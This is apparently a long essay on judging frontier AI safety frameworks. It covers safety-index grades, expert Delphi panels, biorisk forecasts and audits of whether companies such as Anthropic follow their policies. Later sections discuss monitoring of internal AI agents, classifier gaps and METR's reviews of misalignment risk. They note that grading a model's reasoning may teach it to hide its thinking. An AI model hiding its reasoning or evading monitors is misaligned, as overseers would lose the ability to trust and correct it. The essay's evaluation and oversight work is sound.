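| Information sharing | 10 | B+ (3.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| **Equal weights** | | 2.55 | 1.05 |
| **Half the weight on existential safety** | | 2.05 | 0.63 |

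For Anthropic, the other five grades average 2.8, so the new score is

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 2.05

For Meta they average 1.26, which gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63. If the institute's cut-offs apply, Anthropic drops from a C+ to a C and Meta from a D to an F. The order of the top four companies stays the same, so the ranking is more robust than the grades.

These figures are approximate. Averaging the letter grades with equal weights gives Anthropic 2.55 and Meta 1.05, while the institute published 2.66 and 1.32. The published score is higher for all nine companies, by between 0.06 and 0.31, as one would expect if the institute rounds down when converting scores to letters. An F can represent any score up to 0.7, so Meta's 0.63 is probably too low.

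Averaging the reviewers' grades also hides how much they disagreed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate inter-rater agreement. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies that fund research in their field, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without naming anyone.

The published comments show at least some disagreement. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

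Outsiders can roughly check the panel's consistency by comparing the grades it gave the same document at different times. OpenAI last revised its framework in April 2025 and xAI in August 2025, so the reviewers graded the same two documents in December and again the following summer. OpenAI got a C+ both times, but xAI went from a D+ to a D. The panel had gained a new member in between, and the reviewers may have become stricter. A one-step change in grade therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything changed at the company.

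Anthropic's grade for frameworks also moved one step, from C+ to B-, even though the company had weakened its promise to pause between the two grades. One reviewer said this change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but the reviewers also credited Anthropic with detailed definitions and a new commitment to outside reviews. Because a single grade combines these judgments, it cannot show that a framework has become both more thorough and less binding.

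### How far different raters agree

If two groups of raters rank the companies in the same order, that is some reason to trust both. Five companies have both a SaferAI score and a published framework that the index's reviewers graded.

| Company | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Index grade for frameworks | Index rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | B- | 1 | 0 |
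| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | C+ | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | C- | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | C | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | D | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders match. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* companies and squared differences that add up to 2, it is

1 − (6 × 2) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12 / (5 × 24) = 0.9

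This apparently strong agreement is unlikely to be luck, since only five of the 120 ways to order five companies would match SaferAI's order this well. But the correlation is unstable with so few companies. In December the index's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, and Meta and xAI a D+ each. With those grades, the correlation falls to 0.58.

The two groups also read different documents. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, whereas the summer reviewers had version 3.2. Google DeepMind and Meta had also issued new versions in April 2026. The correlation was still higher in the summer than in December, when Anthropic's version 2.2 was in force, even though scoring different versions would probably lower it. This suggests that part of the 0.9 correlation is due to chance in which ties the reviewers broke.

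A more serious problem is that the ratings are not independent. The Future of Life Institute organized its domain on safety frameworks around SaferAI's four dimensions and used evidence SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers did the scoring. If SaferAI had missed an important passage or left out an important criterion, the reviewers could easily have missed it too. An evaluator who has already counted SaferAI's score should therefore give the index's grade on frameworks very little additional weight.

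Rank correlation also doesn't measure how good or bad the raters think the companies are. The raters agree that Anthropic comes first but disagree about how close its framework is to adequate. Anthropic's 34% from SaferAI is about a third of the available marks, while a B- is worth 2.7 out of 4.0, or about two thirds.

A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, shows how much the ranking depends on what raters look at. Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs it, scores companies on actions they could take to make AI safer. A copy from July 2025 gives Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5% and xAI 3%. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's, but the two scorecards differ widely on Meta. In the version that Stelling and colleagues cite, AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%.

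Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap to their focus on written commitments. Meta's framework is more explicit about how the company models risks and monitors released systems, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch credits what companies do outside their frameworks, including research, which accounts for most of Meta's 5%.

The order of the companies also differs between its categories. Google DeepMind scored 26% for planning and OpenAI scored zero, but OpenAI scored 32% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind scored 13%. The weight Stein-Perlman gives each category partly determines which of the two comes second overall.

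The two scorecards measure different things, so both can be right about Meta. When a company scores high for its framework's text and low for its conduct, someone judging the framework has reason to check whether the company does what it wrote.

### Whether grades change what companies do

Public grades make practices easy to compare. The institute's evidence sheets list what each framework contains on a given subject, with page numbers. On audits, for example, Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year. The review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. OpenAI provides for independent audits of its security controls. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe no audits. A regulator can see from this that audits are feasible, and a company that calls them impractical has to explain why its rivals promise them.

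Corporate customers can also use the index to compare suppliers, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any one model performs in use.

Grades might also reduce risk by embarrassing companies into doing better. The Future of Life Institute presents the results as a contest, as in Hardin's (2025) press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. The institute says the *Financial Times*, *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and many other outlets covered earlier editions.

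If the pressure worked, scores should rise. The table starts with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| **Average of the five** | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.78 |

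The average score has hardly changed in a year. Anthropic scored much lower in the first edition (2.13, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*), but that edition used 42 indicators, so the later rise may come from the change of method. The flat trend since then is only weak evidence that grading has no effect. The newest edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered scores, and companies might have done worse if nobody had graded them.

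Meta is the most promising case. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework in April 2026. But California's law had come into force in January, and the reviewers linked Meta's new attitude to a change of leadership. Companies also copy one another. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and both had done so by May 2024, before the index existed.

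Attributing a change to one of the panel's recommendations is just as hard. In July the index advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before using it widely within the company. In August OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra during development. OpenAI's stated reasons were the model's possible cyber capabilities and a security incident, although the change looks like a response to the index.

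Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that several of the graded companies have weakened their safety pledges. Results for transparency, which should be easier to improve than safety, are not encouraging either. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has scored developers on transparency since 2023. In the December 2025 edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI were among the companies that scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models.

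The clearest effect of the AI Safety Index, a modest one, is that outsiders learned something about Google DeepMind's internal whistleblowing policy. The company described the policy in its answers to the institute's survey, and the institute published them. There is no comparable evidence that a grade has led a company to strengthen a safeguard or delay a model.

### The reviewers and the institute behind them

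The institute chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Also on the panel are Sneha Revanur, who founded and leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who founded and leads Evitable and initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

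The institute also takes a side in the debate over regulation. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that the situation can only work out if everyone has to meet binding safety standards. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, said in the same article that corporate self-governance is not enough on its own. Low grades support the case for regulation. The grades could still be right, since people who have studied the evidence closely may favour regulation because of what they found. But a panel chosen by the companies would probably have been more lenient.

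A reviewer who is equally strict with every company lowers all the scores but doesn't change their order. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that no company scored above a C+.

The choice of indicators could also introduce bias. One of the ten indicators for information sharing records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company can reject that position and still have excellent safeguards. But the effect on the overall score is small. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, and moving from an F to an A on it would raise that score by 0.07 points.

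The published evidence is the best defence against the charge of bias, because sceptics can read the same sheets as the reviewers, follow the links and assign their own grades. But the institute publishes only selected comments from reviewers, so sceptics cannot retrace how a reviewer reached a grade. SaferAI gives its reasoning for every score.

The sheets also depend on what companies choose to reveal, and Anthropic leads partly because it reveals more. The institute cannot verify most of the companies' claims, and it does not grade how well they protect their models' weights, because they rarely disclose enough.

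Even a fair panel would face a selection effect. When Krishan raised the pattern in the rankings, Tegmark called it an interesting question whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest companies and have been at it the longest, but he declined to speculate. Rich companies can afford more testers, more security staff and better-written policies. If that explains their grades, they might have been just as safe without a framework.

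## Running a Delphi panel on what reduces risk

The reviewers for the AI Safety Index graded companies, but the grades don't measure how much a particular practice lowers risk. An evaluator who has no trials or accident records can ask experts to estimate this. The usual method is a Delphi panel, which researchers at RAND, an American research organization, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how the whole group answered, and usually why, and can revise their own answers.

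### Setting up the panel

The organizers first decide whom to invite. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by MIT FutureTech, used a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. Members needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research. Only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. Outsiders have less reason to defend the companies, but they also know less about how a company responds internally when a safety test threatens a launch date.

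Experts who accept an invitation to take part may also differ from those who decline. Saeri's team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. The team acknowledges that volunteers may worry about AI more than experts in general do.

Wording can change the results a good deal. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth of 24 risks when the panel rated severity, but eighth when members named the three risks that concerned them most. Part of the difference comes from who answered, since members rated severity only for risks they knew about but could name any risk as a concern. Similarly, if the organizers of a panel on safety frameworks ask whether capability thresholds reduce risk, each member may imagine a different threshold, company and harm. A better question would specify the framework, the harm, the period and what the company would do without the framework.

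Anonymity keeps members from deferring to whoever is most famous, and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Feedback is more useful if it includes reasons, because a member who reads them may discover a mistake in their own thinking or the majority's, rather than learning only that others disagree. Saeri and colleagues showed the panel charts of all the answers along with members' written comments. They also filled in each member's previous answers to save time, which probably made it easier to leave an answer unchanged.

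Who drops out also matters, because agreement rises if dissenters get tired of being outvoted and leave, even if nobody changes their mind. In the MIT study, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

Organizers also have to decide what to do with disagreement that remains. *Study protocol for developing deprescribing clinical practice guidelines*, a plan for medical advice on stopping unnecessary drugs, calls for listing points the panel cannot agree on as "Areas of Debate". In a variant called the Policy Delphi, organizers study the disagreement itself. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used it with 29 European experts on AI governance. They let new people join in the second round and did not ask anyone to refine earlier answers, because they wanted a wide range of views more than a consensus.

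For a safety framework, the minority's reasons are worth keeping whichever variant the organizers choose. If two of twenty panelists have easily bypassed a company's filters themselves, their comments may be more useful than the panel's median answer.

### How the consensus rule changes the result

In this invented example, 20 experts rate how much each of two measures would reduce risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal).

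| Rating | Outside audits | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 |

One common rule is that a measure has consensus if at least 70% of the panel rate it 4 or 5. By this rule, the panel reached consensus on audits, which 14 of the 20 members (exactly 70%) rated 4 or 5, but not on thresholds, which 45% rated that highly.

Another common rule requires the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, to be no more than 1. For audits, the middle half runs from 2 to 5, a range of 3, so they fail. For thresholds, it runs from 3 to 4, so they pass. The two rules therefore give opposite results for both measures, even though the answers are the same.

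For some of their questions, Saeri and colleagues used a stricter rule that required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Both invented measures would fail. Only 70% of the answers on audits are within one point of the median of 5. The answers on thresholds are all within one point of the median of 3, but only 55% are exactly on it.

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* explains that consensus can mean that experts agree with a statement or that they agree with one another. Most of the invented panel favours audits, but a sizeable group is sceptical, while nearly everyone is lukewarm about thresholds. Readers need the full spread of answers to see this difference.

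Organizers who choose the consensus rule after seeing the answers can pick one that produces consensus on the measure they prefer. Changing the cut-off can be enough, since audits would reach consensus at 70% but not at 75%. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of 287 studies, lists both among the usual cut-offs, along with 80%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which compares earlier reviews, reports that 89% of the studies in one review had defined consensus in advance, but fewer than half had in three others.

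### Do experts think audits work?

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. Depending on the type of risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits before deployment would effectively reduce it. Unlike in a Delphi panel, the experts did not revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

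RAND's panel was much less enthusiastic. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 experts in the United States on 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The panel rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising. It rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the most promising.

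| | Uuk and colleagues | Romanosky and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76 | 24 | 272 |
| Rounds | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| When they answered | 2024 | January–February 2025 | September–November 2025 |
| Subject | 27 measures | 11 categories of measure | 24 risks |
| Main judgment | Would it effectively reduce risk? | Is it desirable and feasible? | How likely is each level of harm? |

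The two panels probably disagree about audits mostly because they were asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. The RAND panel judged whether measures were desirable and feasible. Someone could agree in the survey that a good audit reduces risk and then tell RAND that Congress will never require one, without contradicting themselves. In the survey, 98% of respondents also called audits technically feasible, but that question didn't cover political feasibility.

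Some real disagreement may remain, because experts who doubt that audits work will also find them less desirable. Organizers can avoid this ambiguity by asking about effect, cost and political prospects separately. Ojanen and colleagues asked experts separately how desirable and how probable various policies were. The experts thought some of the most desirable policies, such as greater citizen participation, were less likely to happen. A single overall rating would have made a good policy with poor prospects look mediocre.

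Judgments of feasibility can also go out of date. The RAND panel grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories over its three rounds, yet Illinois has since made audits mandatory for large frontier developers. The panel's pessimism was mainly about the federal government, though, and Romanosky and colleagues suggested that progress might depend on the states. The new law is not evidence of whether audits reduce harm.

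The survey's high approval of audits is weak evidence too, because the experts approved of so much else. Uuk and colleagues chose measures partly because they could plausibly reduce risk or because experts had already recommended them, so widespread agreement was to be expected. A panel that endorses most of the measures it is shown will endorse many that don't work, so the likelihood ratio of its endorsement is close to 1. The experts also didn't estimate how large the reductions would be.

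The differences between measures are more informative. Among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues prioritise, risk thresholds that a third party sets and that trigger an immediate halt got between 51% and 78% agreement. Reporting incidents and sharing security information got between 70% and 91%. The experts were more confident in telling others about problems than in risk thresholds, the mechanism at the centre of most safety frameworks, even when the company doesn't set the thresholds itself.

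### The gap between MIT's two scenarios

Saeri and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts did this first for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organizations and governments continue what they are doing but add no further AI-specific measures. They then did it for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, which includes practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

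| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

If these figures are treated as an estimate of effect, the panel expects mitigations to remove roughly 40% to 60% of the chance of catastrophe from these four risks. That would be a large effect, but it is not an estimate of what safety frameworks achieve. The leading companies already had frameworks by September 2025, so business as usual includes them. Both scenarios therefore include whatever effect the frameworks were having, and the gap between the scenarios shows only what further efforts might add.

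We also don't know what those further efforts are. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. One may have imagined better filters and another an international treaty. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers. They also did not ask which mitigations would work.

Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, which was also predictable. The same experts rated both scenarios, and few who have just rated a risk will say that sensible efforts to reduce it would make no difference. The catastrophe estimates fell furthest for some of the risks that started highest, but those also had the most room to fall.

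Even careful answers to such questions may not isolate the effect of the mitigations. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example that forecasters may correctly predict a worse economy if the Democrats win an election, but only because a bad economy would make the Democrats win. Similarly, governments may be more likely to act on AI if an accident has shown that it is more dangerous than people thought. An expert who takes that into account will estimate a higher risk in the scenario with mitigations and so understate the mitigations' effect. Another may imagine that governments act because they are unusually competent and cooperative, and credit the mitigations with benefits that come from better government.

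### Whether agreement makes a panel accurate

Two classic reviews disagree about whether Delphi improves accuracy. *An Evaluation of Delphi* (Woudenberg, 1991) found no evidence that it was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, and attributed the consensus it produces mainly to pressure to conform. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. But many of the experiments used students and questions with known answers, conditions that differ greatly from asking specialists about catastrophes that have never happened.

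Even if members don't pressure one another, they may share an error. The errors that differ between people tend to cancel out in an average, while an error that everyone shares stays. If the individual errors are independent, the typical error of the average of *n* experts is

√(shared error² + individual error² / *n*)

Suppose the shared error is 10 percentage points and the individual errors are typically 20. One expert will typically be off by about 22 points, a panel of 24, the size of RAND's, by 10.8, and a panel of 272 by 10.1. Adding 248 experts to the smaller panel therefore reduces the typical error by only 0.7 points. Published confidence intervals don't account for the shared error. For catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues give an interval of about 17% to 26%, which reflects only how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts,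 who could all be wrong in the same way.

Forecasters have repeatedly shared the same errors about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's on the 38 questions that now have answers. On AI, however, nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

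Later forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, contrasts this estimate with September 2026, when OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the prize problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026 about the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

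Experts have also overestimated the danger from AI, so we can't correct their forecasts simply by assuming that AI will be more dangerous than they expect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with the results of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI. Virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off, predicting 40%.

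So experts underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much novices would gain from using the models. A forecast of real harm depends on both judgments, and it isn't obvious which error will affect it more.

We also can't easily tell which panel members to trust most. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's beliefs about long-term risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns more generally that forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long-term, vague ones.

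Convergence is more reassuring when it follows new evidence. After forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial and saw one another's predictions, their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak became noticeably closer, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They received both kinds of information together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the convergence.

### An estimate for safeguards against biological risk

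A panel's estimate can be more useful if the organizers specify the danger and the safeguards. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

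The experts then estimated the risk assuming two protections. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and defend the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With both protections, the median estimate fell to 0.4%. AI had added 0.95 percentage points to the estimated risk, and the protections removed 0.85 of them, or about 89%. These differences are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

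An AI company cannot credit its safety framework with the whole 89%, because it doesn't control the screening of DNA orders. The estimate also assumes that the company has put the safeguards in place, so it covers only the last link in the chain from text to harm.

Williams and colleagues specified what AI could do, so their estimate for the safeguards doesn't depend on when AI will be able to do it. That matters because the panel predicted the timing poorly. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

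That early success also shows a weakness of such conditional forecasts. The median expert had said that if AI matched the virologists, the annual risk would be 1.5%, five times the baseline. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters after o3 had passed the test and before the trial results came out, they put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. The two panels had different members and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that experts may react less to a dangerous capability when it arrives than they predict they will. Their estimates of how safeguards would change the risk may be equally unreliable.

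### When to rely on a panel

A panel may be the best evidence available on questions that neither testing nor past experience can answer, such as those about unprecedented catastrophes, untried measures, or the share of total risk that a framework covers. An evaluator can test a company's filters, but not how much of the danger comes from threats the framework never mentions. A varied group of experts will probably think of more of these threats than a single analyst would.

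The reasons panel members give are often more useful than the number they settle on. If several experts independently describe the same way a safeguard could fail, someone can test for it, whether or not their probability estimate is right.

A panel adds little when its members have all read the same few reports or when the question assumes most of the answer. Experts who assume that companies carry out a measure well, under competent supervision, have ruled out the most common reasons it fails. If someone can run a trial or hire attackers, the result should replace the panel's estimate, as it did when the laboratory trial measured 5% against a forecast of 27%. GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence, likewise treats expert opinion as an interpretation of evidence, not a category of evidence.

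An evaluator can make a panel easier to check by including questions that will have answers within months. Members could predict, for example, how long outside testers will need to get past a particular company's filters, then estimate how much harm those filters would prevent. An accurate prediction wouldn't prove that the harm estimate is right. But if most of the panel expects the filters to hold for weeks and the testers get through in an afternoon, the evaluator has reason to discount the panel's estimate of the harm prevented.

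## Checking whether the company follows its policy

Expert panels usually assume that the company will carry out the measure they are rating. An adherence check tests that assumption against the company's records. For each promise in the framework, a reviewer works out what records the company would have if it had kept the promise, then looks for them.

### From a promise to a record

An evaluator first lists the commitments that are specific enough for the company to break. The left column of the table lists several from Anthropic's policy, based on GovAI's account of version 3.0, and the other columns give possible ways to check them.

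| Commitment | Record that would show it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Publication dates | Anyone |
| Keep classifiers and access controls on models above the chemical and biological thresholds | Configuration logs for every route to the model | Someone with access to the systems |
| Share unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance | Access lists, interviews with staff | Someone with access to the staff |
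| Let staff report possible violations anonymously | A log of reports and the company's responses | Someone bound to confidentiality |
| Have a third party review procedural compliance each year | The reviewer's findings and contract | Anyone, if the company publishes them |

A risk report is a company's periodic written argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic published its first with version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and its second on 14 August, just under six months later, so it kept its promise on timing. Anthropic describes the items in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one would be embarrassing but would not breach the policy.

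Promises to keep something running are harder to check than promises to publish. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The company then raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". An auditor who visited on one day and only asked whether Anthropic used classifiers would have missed the gap, because the answer would have been yes.

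Sampling gives an auditor a better chance of finding such a gap. Suppose 2% of the AI agents working inside a company run without the monitoring its framework requires. An auditor who examines 50 agents at random will find at least one unmonitored agent with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. With 150 agents, the probability is 95%. But an auditor can only sample from the list the company provides, which may be incomplete. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that its own search for security incidents had missed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

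The auditor's report should then class each commitment as kept, broken, not yet due or impossible to determine, and give the date and cause of each breach. It should also state what the company withheld. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a usable model for this. METR states at the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. This helps readers, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or the main objection.

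### Three degrees of access

The most readily available evidence of adherence is what the company reports about itself, which can be surprisingly frank. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and repeated exposure of a model's written reasoning to grading during training. Grading the reasoning may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Companies have little reason to invent lapses, so an admission is good evidence that one occurred. If a company reports no lapses, that is much weaker evidence that there were none, because it may have missed one or chosen not to mention it.

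Outsiders can also review the company's documents, as METR has done several times for Anthropic. In March METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers don't have that evidence for a model that only the company uses.

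A document can also show how thin the evidence is. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they were no longer very informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether the model could automate research. But a reviewer cannot easily tell from a document what the company left out.

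The main argument for putting evaluators inside the company is that outside testing can miss important risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Risk also depends on procedures, such as whether monitors cover every deployment, and testing the model alone can't reveal those. Apollo is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing seems right.

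Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

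### METR's reviews of October and November 2026

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn, on very different terms. The table also includes METR's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which METR (2026) summarized in September.

| | September: Mythos 5.1 | October: misalignment | November: automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus ten business days of testing | The internal risk report only | The private risk report, extensive internal data and staff interviews |
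| Anthropic's rights over the text | To review and edit it | To redact it or veto publication | To redact non-public information |
| Outcome | Both agreed on a final text | No redactions, minor changes of wording | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Neither review was a full audit of compliance. METR examined whether the company's argument about risk was sound, which is only part of what the framework requires.

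#### October: low risk, for the wrong reason

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered.

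When a model is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its low risk is little evidence that the framework works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from such a model will be low with probability 0.98 if the framework works and 0.96 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so a finding of low risk raises the probability that the framework works from 50% to only 50.5%. If the model is capable enough to be dangerous and the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the same finding raises it from 50% to 73%. The finding is most informative when the model is capable enough to be dangerous, which is also when a mistake would do the most damage.

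Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal report, including examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the report, so they did not inspect the monitoring itself.

#### November: an estimate next to the line

METR had far more material for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models that existed on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

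The dispute was over whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In its public report, Anthropic said the speed-up was considerable but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private text as more hesitant. There Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

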